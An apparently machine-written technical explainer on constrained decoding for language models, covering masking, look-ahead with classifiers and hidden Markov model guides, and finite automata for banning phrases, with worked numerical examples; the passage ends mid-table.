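# Constrained decoding with finite-state look-ahead: how it blocks forbidden text and what its guarantees cover

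## Why blocking forbidden text requires looking ahead

Constrained decoding methods control what a language model writes by adjusting its word choices as it generates text, without retraining it. Developers use them to get valid JSON or SQL, to force given keywords into a sentence, or to keep certain strings out. The simplest version rules out any next word that would break the rule. More elaborate versions also estimate where each possible next word is likely to lead, and some get this estimate from a second, much smaller model for which the calculation is manageable.

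### The distribution to aim for

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. For any text so far, the model gives each token a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program around the model, the decoder, draws one token at random in proportion to them (this is sampling), appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product over its steps:

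p(x₁…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Let α be a constraint on the finished text, such as a ban on certain strings. The usual goal, as Sun and Meel (2026) state it in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, is to sample from p(text | α), the model's own distribution conditioned on the constraint. Conditioning gives texts that break α probability zero and multiplies the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor, so an allowed text that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) derive the same distribution as the one closest to the original model among those that never break the constraint.

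One way to hit this target exactly is to let the model write freely, check the result and start over if it fails. This works well when the model rarely breaks the ban. However, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the share of drafts that pass can become tiny under harder constraints. The decoder then has to steer toward text that meets the constraint as it writes.

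Bayes' rule tells it how. The probability that the next token is v and the finished text satisfies α factors in two ways: as p(v | text so far) × p(α | text so far, v), or as p(α | text so far) × p(v | text so far, α). Setting the two products equal and dividing gives

p(v | text so far, α) = p(v | text so far) × p(α | text so far, v) / p(α | text so far)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can drop it and rescale at the end. Each candidate v needs the weight

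p(v | text so far) × p(α | text so far, v)

The model already supplies p(v | text so far) at every step. The look-ahead probability, p(α | text so far, v), is the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if v comes next. It is hard to compute because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that lead to a text satisfying the constraint. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations to consider.

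In general, no shortcut avoids the enumeration. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for a constraint as simple as "the text ends at exactly position L". Their proof constructs a model that writes m random bits, treats them as true-or-false values for the m variables of a formula, and ends the text at once if those values make the formula true. The probability of ending at position m + 1 is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute the probability could count the solutions. This is a worst-case result over a broad class of models, and it does not rule out good approximations. The constraint is trivial, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose next step may depend on the entire text before it. Pachet and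 Roy note that the same sum is tractable for a model whose memory of the past fits in a bounded number of states.

### Masking: is the token still permissible?

Suppose a recipe assistant for a school kitchen must never write "peanut butter". The text so far is "Spread the toast with", two tokens remain, and each word counts as one token. The model gives "peanut" a probability of 0.6 and "jam" 0.4. After "peanut" it gives "butter" 0.95 and "paste" 0.05. After "jam" nothing can go wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

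The correct weights are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "peanut" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "jam". After rescaling, the assistant should write "peanut" 7% of the time and "jam" 93% of the time.

Masking is the standard technique. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest. Dang and colleagues say that open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar do this, and OpenAI's API also offers constrained decoding. In the toast sentence, masking changes nothing at the first step because "peanut" alone breaks no rule. At the second step, the probability of "butter" drops to zero and that of "paste" rises to one. The assistant therefore writes "peanut paste" 60% of the time, compared with 3% without the constraint.

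Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, and later papers measure it. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of five binary digits, all equally likely, with the rule that a string starting with 0 must be 00000. Seventeen strings qualify, so each should appear with probability 1/17. Masking produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for the first digit, and only zeros can follow a 0. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking amounts to setting the look-ahead probability to one for every allowed token, and is exact only where the true probability is the same for all of them.

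Nie and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the model Qwen3-8B, they found distances from 0.17 to 0.68 on small sets of valid JSON strings, and 0.996 on balanced brackets of length 16. The bracket result is extreme because the unconstrained model produced a valid string only about once in ten million tries.

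Masking usually distorts the distribution less than that. Let ε be the probability that the unconstrained model would break the ban. Masking never lowers the probability of an allowed token, so every allowed text keeps at least its original probability. The same is true of exact conditioning. The two distributions therefore share at least 1 − ε of their mass, and the distance between them is at most ε. If a model would write the forbidden string once in a thousand texts, masking nearly matches exact conditioning. In the toast sentence, ε is 0.57 and the distance is 0.53. The distortion can be large only when the prompt makes the forbidden text likely, which is also when the ban matters most.

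Masking can also leave a required structure unfinished, though this problem doesn't affect bans. Dang and colleagues point out that a decoder can keep opening JSON brackets, each one permitted, until it runs out of tokens with none of them closed. A text that has so far avoided a forbidden string can stop anywhere and still comply. Masking is therefore enough to enforce a plain ban, and look-ahead keeps the rest of the text reading like something the model would write. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) show this difference in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* with a sentence that must end with "in the park". A tool that only masks produced a garbled fragment about a silhouette with the phrase added at the end. Their look-ahead method, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

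### Classifiers trained on unfinished text

The first practical look-ahead methods trained a neural network to estimate the missing probability. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a small language model that can write in two modes, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. Comparing how probable the text is in each mode gives, by Bayes' rule, the probability that it belongs to the wanted class. Two passes through the small model score every candidate token, whereas an ordinary classifier would need one pass per candidate. When Krause and colleagues steered the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 away from toxic text, the time per token on their hardware rose from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. They also raised the class probability to a power greater than one, which strengthened the steering but departed from the weight given by Bayes' rule.

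Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on prefixes. They cut each training text off at every position and labelled each piece with the property of the finished text, so the classifier learned to predict how an unfinished text would turn out. The effect resembles planning. In a rhyming task, the system needed a tenth syllable to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables it wrote "pretty" so that "clear" would be the tenth. It completed 44% of Shakespeare's couplets with correct metre, rhyme and ending, while the unguided model completed none. Yang and Klein say that the method cannot fully guarantee that the finished text will have the property.

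FUDGE's classifier can be trained on texts that the language model didn't write, in which case it learns to predict how those texts end instead of how the model's own would. NADO, a 2022 system by Meng and colleagues, removes this mismatch by training on the language model's own samples, with a checker labelling each finished one. NADO also has an error bound. If the network's estimate is within a factor c of the true look-ahead probability at every prefix, then for texts of length L, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the ideal output and the actual output is below (2L + 2) ln c.

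That condition fails exactly where a ban applies. Once the forbidden string is in the text, the true look-ahead probability is zero, and a network that outputs a small positive number is not within any factor of zero. Suppose an accurate classifier scores "peanut butter" at 0.01 and "peanut paste" at 0.99, but the language model gives "butter" a probability of 0.95 and "paste" 0.05. Multiplying the two gives weights of 0.0095 and 0.0495, so the forbidden phrase still appears 16% of the time after "peanut". A similar problem shows up in practice. Zhang and colleagues compare methods on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence using three to five given words. FUDGE met the requirement in 47.0% of test cases, NADO in 88.8% of development cases, and Ctrl-G in all of them.

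Another approach keeps the mask and trains a predictor only to reweight the tokens it allows. Özgü and colleagues do this for grammars, using a very small network that takes the parser's current state and the candidate token as input and is trained on 1,000 samples per grammar. Averaged across their grammars, this reduced divergence from the target to between a quarter and a fifth of what masking alone gives, with no more than 1.25 times the running time. Because the mask stays in place, the text remains valid even if a bad prediction makes it odd.

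### A guide model with an exact answer

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) used the language model for p(v | text so far) but computed the look-ahead term with a guide model, a small sequence model for which the sum over all continuations can be computed quickly and exactly. They trained the guide to imitate the language model using samples from it, a step known as distillation. This training doesn't involve the constraint, so one guide can serve many different bans, whereas FUDGE and NADO need new training for each type of constraint.

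In Ctrl-G, the 2024 extension of this work, a finite automaton keeps track of the constraint. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of

- a finite set of states Q,
- the vocabulary V,
- a transition function δ, which maps each pair of a state and a token to one next state,
- a start state q₀,
- a set F of accepting states within Q.

The automaton starts in q₀, moves once per token, and accepts the text if it is in a state of F after the last token. To ban "peanut butter", three states are enough: one for when no part of the phrase is pending, one for when the last token was "peanut", and one for when the full phrase has appeared. Only the first two are accepting states, and no token leads out of the third. In a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), one token may lead to several next states.

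The guide is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position t the model is in a hidden state zₜ, one of h possibilities, and that state emits the token xₜ. Three tables of numbers define it: the initial probabilities p(z₁), the transition probabilities p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) and the emission probabilities p(xₜ | zₜ). Together they give

p(x₁…xₙ, z₁…zₙ) = p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) p(x₂ | z₂) × … × p(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) p(xₙ | zₙ)

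The useful property is that, once zₜ is fixed, earlier tokens have no further influence on later ones. Everything in the past that bears on the future fits into h numbers, one per hidden state. The forward algorithm keeps them up to date. It starts from p(z₁, x₁) = p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) and, for each new token, computes

p(zₜ, x₁…xₜ) = p(xₜ | zₜ) × Σ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) p(zₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁), summing over zₜ₋₁

Each update takes on the order of h² multiplications, regardless of the text's length. Dividing the h results by their total gives the probability of each hidden state given the text.

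Back to the toast. Suppose the guide has two hidden states, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 for the next position, and that A emits "peanut" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If "peanut" comes next, the forward values are 0.54 and 0.04, so the guide is in state A with probability 0.93. Let "butter" follow from A with probability 0.85 and from B with probability 0.1. The guide's look-ahead probability for "peanut" is then 1 − (0.93 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.1), or about 0.2. With longer texts and larger automata the principle is the same:

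p_hmm(α | text so far, v) = Σ p(z | text so far, v) × p(α | z, s), summing over hidden states z

where s is the automaton's state after v, and a backward recursion fills in the table of p(α | z, s) before writing begins.

With a look-ahead probability of 0.2, "peanut" gets a weight of 0.12 against 0.4 for "jam". The assistant therefore writes "peanut" 23% of the time instead of the correct 7%, because the guide underestimates how likely "butter" is to follow "peanut". But after "peanut", the word "butter" sends the automaton into a state from which no continuation is acceptable. The sum for "butter" is then empty, so its weight is zero whatever numbers the guide's tables contain.

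The look-ahead is exact for the guide model but approximate for the language model, and the approximation can be crude. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a standard HMM the phrase "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". The HMM's predictions for the next word barely changed, although "season" and "game" clearly fit "coach" better.

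### Bans and attributes

The same paper by Yidou-Weng and colleagues reports two different kinds of result for an improved guide: 100% of outputs satisfied their syntactic constraints, and average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015.

A simple program can check whether a finished text contains a banned string. This makes it possible to give every text that contains the string a probability of exactly zero, and to prove that no finished output will contain it. The guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit. It doesn't cover what the model prefers or whether the text means the right thing, a limit that *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses for masking. For example, an assistant that can never write "peanut butter" can still suggest a spread made from ground peanuts.

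Toxicity has no such definition. Instead, a classifier scores the finished text between 0 and 1, and the look-ahead term becomes the average of that score over possible continuations, called the expected attribute probability. Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, illustrate this with the words "It's a pain". The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" 0.1. Several likely continuations of "in" are rude, so its expected score for being non-toxic is 0.1, against 0.8 for "to". Multiplying each probability by its score gives weights of 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more likely choice. "In" still keeps more than a quarter of the combined weight, as perhaps it should, since "a pain in the neck" is harmless. No token gets a weight of zero here, so no text is ruled out. The toxicity figure of 0.015 was measured on particular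 prompts with a particular scorer, and it could change with a different scorer or more hostile prompts.

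## Writing a ban as a finite automaton

Three states were enough to ban "peanut butter" because no part of that phrase repeats. Suppose the school's recipe assistant must also avoid "coconut", and let the automaton read single letters for now. If the text so far is "coco" and the next letter is another "c", the match that began at the first "c" fails. A matcher that starts over from the newest "c" will miss the banned word in the typo "cococonut", where "coconut" begins at the third letter.

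### One banned phrase

The solution is for each state to record how much of the phrase the text currently ends with. The University of San Francisco's *String Matching* (2016), a set of lecture notes, defines σ(x) as the length of the longest prefix of the phrase that is also a suffix of the text x. For "coconut", σ is 4 if the text is "add coco" and 3 if it is "cococ", which ends in "coc". If state k means that σ is now k, the transition function is

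δ(k, a) = σ(first k letters of the phrase, followed by a)

Text before the last k letters can't matter, because a match longer than k + 1 ending in the new letter a would need a match longer than k just before it, and k was already the longest.

| State | The text ends in | Next letter → new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the word | c → 1 |
| 1 | c | o → 2, c → 1 |
| 2 | co | c → 3 |
| 3 | coc | o → 4, c → 1 |
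| 4 | coco | n → 5, c → 3 |
| 5 | cocon | u → 6, c → 1 |
| 6 | coconu | t → 7, c → 1 |
| 7 | (the word has appeared) | every letter → 7 |

In states 0 to 6, any letter not in the table leads back to state 0. On "cococonut" the automaton passes through states 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so it detects the banned word.

This way of falling back to a shorter match comes from *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings* (Knuth, Morris and Pratt, 1977), whose algorithm finds every occurrence of a phrase in time proportional to the combined length of the phrase and the text. Zhang and colleagues adapt it for Ctrl-G, where a phrase of n tokens gives a DFA with on the order of n states. A search program would leave state 7 to look for the next occurrence, but one occurrence violates a ban, whatever follows. State 7 is therefore a dead state, which doesn't accept and whose transitions all lead back to it.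 The other seven states accept.

The only letter this automaton rules out is a "t" in state 6. A decoder that wrote letter by letter and only masked could therefore reach "coconu" before it had to avoid a letter. Real decoders emit tokens, and each token takes the automaton through all its letters at once. The token "coconuts" leads to the dead state from state 0, and so does "nut" from state 4. Because the automaton works on letters, it blocks the word however it is split into tokens, while a ban on a single token sequence would miss the other splits.

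### A list of phrases

Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, extended the idea to many words at once. Their example is the list "he", "she", "his", "hers". They first arrange the words in a tree, with one state for each distinct beginning: h, he, her, hers, hi, his, s, sh, she, and the empty start. Words with the same opening letters share states, so these four words, with 12 letters in total, need only ten states.

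Next, the algorithm gives every state a fallback, the state for the longest proper suffix that also begins some word on the list. The fallback of "she" is "he", and that of "his" is "s". The algorithm finds the fallbacks of shorter beginnings first, because those of longer ones depend on them.

On the text "ushers", the automaton stays at the start for "u" and then moves to "s", "sh" and "she". There it reports both "she" and "he", since "she" ends in "he". No word on the list continues "she" with an "r", so it falls back to "he" and goes on to "her". The final "s" completes "hers". Aho and Corasick prove that a text of n letters takes fewer than 2n moves, however many words are on the list. When they put the algorithm into a library search program, the program ran five to ten times as fast. The fallbacks can also be worked out in advance and built into the transition table, which gives an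 ordinary DFA.

For a ban, every state in which some word is complete becomes dead. This makes most of the tree redundant here, because any text containing "she" or "hers" already contains "he". Four states remain: no match, "h", "hi" and dead.

### Combining constraints

Zhang and colleagues introduce DFAs with an example that requires the phrase "gets cold" to appear. Their automaton has the same three-state shape as the one that bans "peanut butter", except that only the last state accepts. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of any DFA gives the opposite constraint, called its complement.

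Exchanging accepting and non-accepting states doesn't work for an NFA, which accepts a text if any of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. An NFA can search for "coconut" with a start state that loops on every letter and a seven-step path that may begin at any "c". After the exchange, the start state accepts. Every text has a path that never leaves the start state, so the new automaton accepts every text, including "coconut".

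To combine two DFAs, one runs them side by side and treats each pair of states as a single state. If a pair accepts only when both halves do, the result is the intersection, and both constraints must hold. If a pair accepts when either half does, the result is the union. Unions can express conditional bans. A school might allow "peanut" only in recipes that also include the words "contains nuts", which is the union of a ban on "peanut" and a requirement for the warning. A text that contains "peanut" can then still satisfy the constraint if the warning is added later. As with unclosed JSON brackets, a decoder that only masks may run out of tokens before it writes the warning.

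Pairing can multiply the number of states. Ten banned words of seven letters need eight states each, so there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Nearly all of these can never occur, and Aho and Corasick's construction needs at most 71 states for the whole list. Required words need more states. One banned word is enough to reject a text, but ten required words can appear in any order, so the state has to record which of the 2¹⁰ possible subsets has appeared so far. Zhang and colleagues build such intersections for the three to five required words of each CommonGen task, using Aho and Corasick's algorithm to accept any inflected form of each word.

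### How large the automaton gets

The automaton's size matters because the look-ahead table needs an entry for every pair of an automaton state and a hidden state of the guide. An NFA can need far fewer states than a DFA for the same constraint. For example, a constraint might require the k-th token from the end to be one of a set of tracked words. An NFA can loop in its start state and, at any tracked word, also begin a path that counts the remaining k − 1 tokens and accepts if the text stops there. This takes k + 1 states. A DFA follows only one path, and the text could stop at any point, so its state has to record which of the last k positions held tracked words. There are 2ᵏ possible records, and each needs its own state. If two records differ at some position, adding the right number of tokens puts that position k-th from the end, and only one of the two texts is then acceptable. For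 k = 20, the NFA needs 21 states and the DFA needs 1,048,576.

Sun and Meel list ten constraint families with gaps of this kind. In the following four, w is the number of tracked words, and the sizes are orders of magnitude.

| Constraint | What the DFA's state must record | NFA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th token from the end is a tracked word | which of the last k tokens were tracked words | k | 2ᵏ |
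| Some tracked word repeats k tokens apart | which tracked words stood at the last k positions | kw | wᵏ |
| Some tracked word occurs exactly once | for each word, whether it has occurred never, once or more often | w | 3ʷ |
| Some tracked word occurs on both sides of a separator | which words occurred before the separator | w | 2ʷ |

They also tested Ctrl-G, which needs a DFA, on 500 constraints from the ten families. Each constraint's NFA had at most 50 states, but even with the smallest possible DFAs, Ctrl-G finished fewer than half of the cases within 256 seconds each. Their method, which works on the NFA directly, finished all of them.

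Similar constraints come up in practice. Dang and colleagues describe a function that takes integers x1 to xn and y1 to yn and requires at least one matching pair. An NFA has one branch per pair and grows linearly with n, while the smallest DFA grows exponentially. For the SQL grammar in their experiments, the character-level NFA has 7,999 states and the DFA has 57,263. At the token level, the NFA has 31,858 states, and building the DFA ran out of memory.

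However, an NFA may accept the same text through several paths, so a calculation that simply adds up path probabilities counts that text more than once.

NFAs also help less with bans than the table suggests. Each constraint in the table requires at least one case of something, and an NFA can give each possible case its own path, but a ban requires that no case occur. For example, a ban might forbid either of two tracked words, a and b, from repeating exactly k tokens apart. For any sequence u of k such words, u′ is the same sequence with a and b exchanged. The text u followed by u′ is allowed. But if v is a different sequence, v followed by u′ breaks the ban, because wherever v differs from u, the word in v appears again k tokens later. Each of the 2ᵏ sequences therefore needs its own state, even in an NFA. Most bans in practice are lists of strings, though, and for these the DFA is small.

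### Nesting and program behaviour

Some constraints, such as requiring balanced brackets at any nesting depth, cannot be expressed by a finite automaton because they need an unlimited number of states. An automaton with n states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets, i and j, between 0 and n. If i closing brackets are then added to each text, the automaton gives both the same verdict, although only the first is balanced. Bans that refer back to earlier text, such as "never repeat a sentence word for word", cannot be expressed for a similar reason when sentences can be of any length.

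Zhang and colleagues point out that decoders limit output length, and that any constraint on texts of bounded length can be represented by a DFA. That DFA may be too large to use, however. To check round and square brackets nested at most d deep, the state has to record which kinds are open and in what order. This gives 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 possibilities, or about two thousand states for ten levels and two million for twenty.

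Masking tools such as XGrammar avoid the problem by using context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves and so describe nesting of any depth. Look-ahead is harder to extend to these grammars. Sun and Meel cite an algorithm that approximately counts the texts of a given length that such a grammar allows, but its proven running time grows with the 57th power of the length.

Conditions on what a program does are further beyond what a finite automaton can express. For example, a line of C that divides 16 by a variable is safe only if the earlier code has excluded zero, and there are endless ways of doing that. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that checks such conditions while a model writes. The decoder covers three kinds of error in C: using a null pointer, dividing by zero and reading a variable before it has a value.

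The method starts from an attribute grammar, a grammar whose rules also compute facts about each part of the program, such as the type of an expression or the variables in scope. An unfinished program has a syntax tree with holes where code is still to come. AGDecode translates this tree into logical formulas in which each hole can become anything the grammar permits there. A division, for example, adds the condition that the divisor isn't zero. An automatic solver then searches for a way to fill the holes so that no execution goes wrong, and if none exists, the decoder rejects the latest token. One generated function asserted that an array pointer wasn't null and later accessed the array. When Maghera and colleagues deleted the assertion, the decoder rejected the bracket that opened the access.

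AGDecode provably rejects exactly those tokens that leave no safe completion, provided that the solver always finds the answer. No solver can do this for every program, because questions about program behaviour are undecidable in general. In conservative mode, AGDecode rejects a token when the solver gives no answer. This keeps the hard guarantee but blocks some valid code. In speculative mode, it accepts the token and relies on a later check of the longer program, so a program has no guarantee if the solver answered none of its last checks.

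Maghera and colleagues ran the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 C tasks, with a limit of five seconds per query. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of queries timed out, depending on the sampling temperature. Rejecting a token took a median of one or two milliseconds, but confirming that a token was safe took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. For comparison, when Dang and colleagues masked with automata, the time per token rose from 1.69 to 1.86 milliseconds. Program length mattered less than what was half-written at the time. Most timeouts came from cases like an array index that so far consists of the letter "i", which could still become any expression that starts with "i". Queries were usually simple once the statement was complete, so checking only at the ends of statements looks more practical.

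The prototype can't backtrack. If a late check fails, any token since the last successful check may be at fault, and the decoder can't replace it. The prototype also lacks a full model of memory, so it can't enforce memory safety in general. People have to write the specification by hand, and any mistake in it carries over into what the solver proves.

### Paraphrases and innocent words

String bans block some acceptable text and miss some unacceptable text because they match wording regardless of meaning. A bank that bars its assistant from writing "guaranteed returns" can also ban "you cannot lose money with this fund" and many other wordings without making the automaton too large. A sentence pattern with four slots and five options for each covers 625 wordings with only 20 phrases, but nobody can think of every wording.

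A ban can make unlisted wordings more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the unconstrained model promises safe returns in half of its answers, with 40% of all answers using the banned words and 10% using other words. Exact conditioning removes the first group and rescales the rest, so the promise now appears in 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of answers. Cutting the rate to a third of the original is probably worth having, but the paraphrases have risen from 10% to 17% of answers, and they all satisfy the constraint.

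A ban can also be too broad. In the school kitchen, someone who wants to cover peanuts, walnuts and coconuts with a single entry might ban the letters "nut". This also rules out nutmeg, butternut squash and any recipe containing the word "minutes". Because most recipes mention minutes, the unconstrained model would break this ban most of the time, and masking can then distort the output badly.

The usual repair is to match whole words. The automaton begins a match only at the start of the text or after a space or punctuation mark, and it enters the dead state only if a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text follows the "t". The assistant can now write "minutes" and "nutmeg", but it can also write "nuts", "peanut" and "coconut" unless someone adds each of them to the list. Adding "nuts" still stops the assistant from writing "this dish contains no nuts".

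## Computing the look-ahead with a hidden Markov model

Once an automaton describes the ban, the guide model can supply the look-ahead probabilities. GeLaTo, the 2023 system by Zhang and colleagues, computed them only for constraints requiring a list of keywords to appear. In 2024, Ctrl-G extended the calculation to every constraint that a DFA can express, including bans.

### Filling in the table

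Ctrl-G works with pairs made up of a hidden state z of the guide and a state s of the automaton. For each pair and each position t, it computes p(α | zₜ, sₜ), the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if the guide and the automaton are in those states after t tokens. It starts at the end. Once all n tokens are there, nothing can change, so

p(α | zₙ, sₙ) = 1 if sₙ is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

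The values for each earlier position follow from those for the next one:

p(α | zₜ, sₜ) = Σ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) × Σ p(α | zₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) × Σ p(v | zₜ₊₁)

The outer sum runs over the next hidden state zₜ₊₁, the middle sum over the next automaton state sₜ₊₁, and the inner sum over all tokens v that take the automaton from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The guide moves to a new hidden state and emits a token, which moves the automaton. The formula sums over all the ways this can happen.

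The recursion works because a pair contains everything about the text so far that affects what can follow. Millions of different texts may lead to the same pair, so the calculation handles their continuations only once.

Texts vary in length, so n is a maximum. Zhang and colleagues pad shorter texts with an end-of-text token and build the HMM so that only another end-of-text token can follow it.

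### Choosing each token

With the table complete, Ctrl-G writes from left to right. At each position t, it

1. computes the forward values p(zₜ, text so far, v) for every candidate token v,
2. finds sₜ, the state that v would take the automaton to, and averages the table entries for sₜ over the hidden states, using the forward values as weights,
3. multiplies this average by the language model's probability for v, and rescales the products so that they add up to one,
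4. draws a token, keeps its forward values and moves the automaton.

The average in step 2 is the guide's look-ahead probability for v, which is zero if v leads to the dead state.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of the tokens x, y and e, every text has three tokens, and the banned phrase is "x y". The guide has two hidden states, A and B, and starts in each with probability 0.5.

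| Hidden state | Next is A | Next is B | Emits x | Emits y | Emits e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The automaton has the same three states as the one for "peanut butter": no x pending, last token x, and dead. The backward recursion gives these look-ahead values for the first two:

| Tokens written | A, no x pending | B, no x pending | A, last token x | B, last token x |
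|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.764 | 0.442 |

The 0.85 is the probability that the third token isn't y if the guide is in A. The guide either stays in A (probability 0.9) and then emits a token other than y (0.9), or moves to B (0.1) and then emits a token other than y (0.4). The total is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

The 0.764 below it comes from the row above. If the next hidden state is A, the guide emits another x with probability 0.6, which leaves a 0.85 chance of success, or e with probability 0.3, which is safe. The chance of success from A is therefore 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 = 0.81. If the next hidden state is B, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.35. Weighting the two by the transition probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.764.

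Now for the first token. The forward values for x are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. The look-ahead probability of x is therefore

(0.30 × 0.764 + 0.05 × 0.442) / 0.35 = 0.718

With only 27 possible texts, this is easy to check by hand. After an x, the guide generates y next with probability 0.2, and a second x followed by y with probability 0.082. These add up to 0.282, which is 1 − 0.718.

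| First token | Language model | Look-ahead | Product | Rescaled | Masking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.359 | 0.435 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.938 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.3 | 0.928 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.3 |

Masking has no effect here because no single token breaks the ban. The look-ahead shifts some probability away from x. It also scores y as slightly safer than e, because a guide that has just emitted y is probably in state B, where x is rare.

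Suppose the decoder draws x anyway, and the language model now gives x, y and e probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The look-ahead is 0 for y, which would complete the banned string, and 0.836 for x. It is 1 for e, because the one token left after e can't form the banned string by itself. The rescaled probabilities are 0.455 for x and 0.545 for e, whereas masking would give each 0.5. At the third and last token, the look-ahead is 1 for every token still allowed, so the method gives the same probabilities as masking.

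Whether 0.435 is close to the correct probability for x depends on how well the guide imitates the language model.

### What the calculation costs

Let m be the number of edges in the automaton, where an edge is a pair of states with at least one token leading from the first to the second. The innermost sum of the recursion, the total probability of the tokens on an edge, depends on the hidden state but not on the position, so Zhang and colleagues compute it once for each edge and hidden state and cache the result. Each of the n positions then requires going through every combination of two hidden states and an edge, which takes O(nmh²) time in total. Filling the cache adds O(mh|V|), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This term is smaller when |V| is below nh. For example, with 32 positions and 4,096 hidden states, nh is 131,072, which is larger than GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

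The "peanut butter" automaton has four edges that avoid the dead state. With the same guide and length, computing the table takes about two billion multiplications, a small job for a graphics processor, while there are around 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts.

Reordering the sums reduces the computation further. The two inner sums don't involve zₜ, so a program can compute them once for each pair of zₜ₊₁ and sₜ and reuse them for every zₜ. For an automaton with k states, the computation then takes on the order of nh(m + kh) operations, which helps when many edges leave each state.

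The resources needed depend mainly on the number of hidden states. *Norm-Q* (2025), a study of how to compress these guides, describes a guide with 4,096 states, which has a 4,096 × 4,096 transition table and a 4,096 × 50,257 emission table, or 223 million numbers in total. Ctrl-G's larger guides have 32,768 states, which multiplies the h² term by 64.

Zhang and colleagues measured the running time with TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The time per token grew roughly linearly with the size of the automaton. As texts got longer, the look-ahead's overhead per token stayed constant while the language model's time per token rose, so the look-ahead takes up a shrinking share of the total. The table depends only on the guide, the automaton and the number of tokens left, not on the prompt, so a service with a fixed list of banned phrases could compute it once and use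 it for every request.

### From required keywords to any automaton

GeLaTo used a recursion without an automaton, tracking which keywords were still missing and which of them the latest tokens might have begun. The amount of computation doubles with each added keyword. The size of a DFA for required keywords also doubles, so Ctrl-G's computation grows the same way. But GeLaTo's recursion also assumed that no keyword begins with the ending of another. Aho and Corasick's construction handles such overlaps, and Ctrl-G's general recursion doesn't have to be derived again when the constraint changes.

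The 2023 paper also looks at a case where multiplying the two probabilities is wrong. The product assumes that the language model isn't already working toward the constraint. If its prompt lists the keywords and its training has taught it to use them, the look-ahead steers it a second time. For such models, Zhang and colleagues took a weighted geometric mean,

p_hmm(v | text so far, α)ʷ × p(v | text so far)¹⁻ʷ

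with w = 0.3, although anything from 0.1 to 0.8 beat the earlier methods. A similar problem can come up with bans. If the prompt tells an assistant not to mention peanut butter, a guide trained on samples without that instruction will overestimate the danger and push the assistant too far from harmless words like "peanut".

### Results on required keywords

The standard test was CommonGen, with GPT-2-large as the language model. GPT-2-large is a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, so the results are mainly of historical interest. BLEU-4, the quality measure in the table, scores a sentence by how many sequences of up to four words it shares with sentences people wrote for the same keywords. A*esque is a search method that looks ahead with heuristics and uses no second model.

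| Method | All keywords present | BLEU-4, model trained with keywords | BLEU-4, model trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 | – |
| NADO (development set) | 88.8% | 30.8 | 26.2 |
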